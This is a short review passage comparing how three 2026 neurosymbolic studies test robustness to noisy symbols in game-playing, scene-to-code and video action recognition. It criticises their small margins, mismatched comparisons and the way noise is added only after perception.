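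*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) tested game-playing systems with 10% of objects missing and random errors in the recorded attributes of the rest. In the submarine game Seaquest, neural, symbolic and hybrid players all did much worse when this noise appeared only after training. The effects differed when training included the same noise, so anyone comparing systems should state which ones were trained with it.

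*Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) describes its system's performance as stable when the symbolic description of a scene is imperfect. The system's score fell from 65 to 55 when 10% of the relations between objects were missing, and to 60 when 10% were wrong. The margins of error are about 8 points, so the test is too small to show whether performance is stable or declines.

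*Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) found that, when recognising actions in video, networks trained end to end withstood noise better than older symbolic methods that ignored uncertainty. A hybrid that tracked its confidence in each symbol did better than both, and its advantage grew as the noise increased. The noise consisted of missing objects, shifted outlines and lower confidence in the detector's output. A network that works directly from video does not use that output, so the comparison is fair only if the network's input contained equivalent noise.

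The game, scene and video tests all add noise after the perception stage. They measure how well the later stages tolerate bad symbols, but not how often a small change to a picture produces such symbols. To measure end-to-end stability, a tester would have to alter the pictures and record both the symbols and the final decision.
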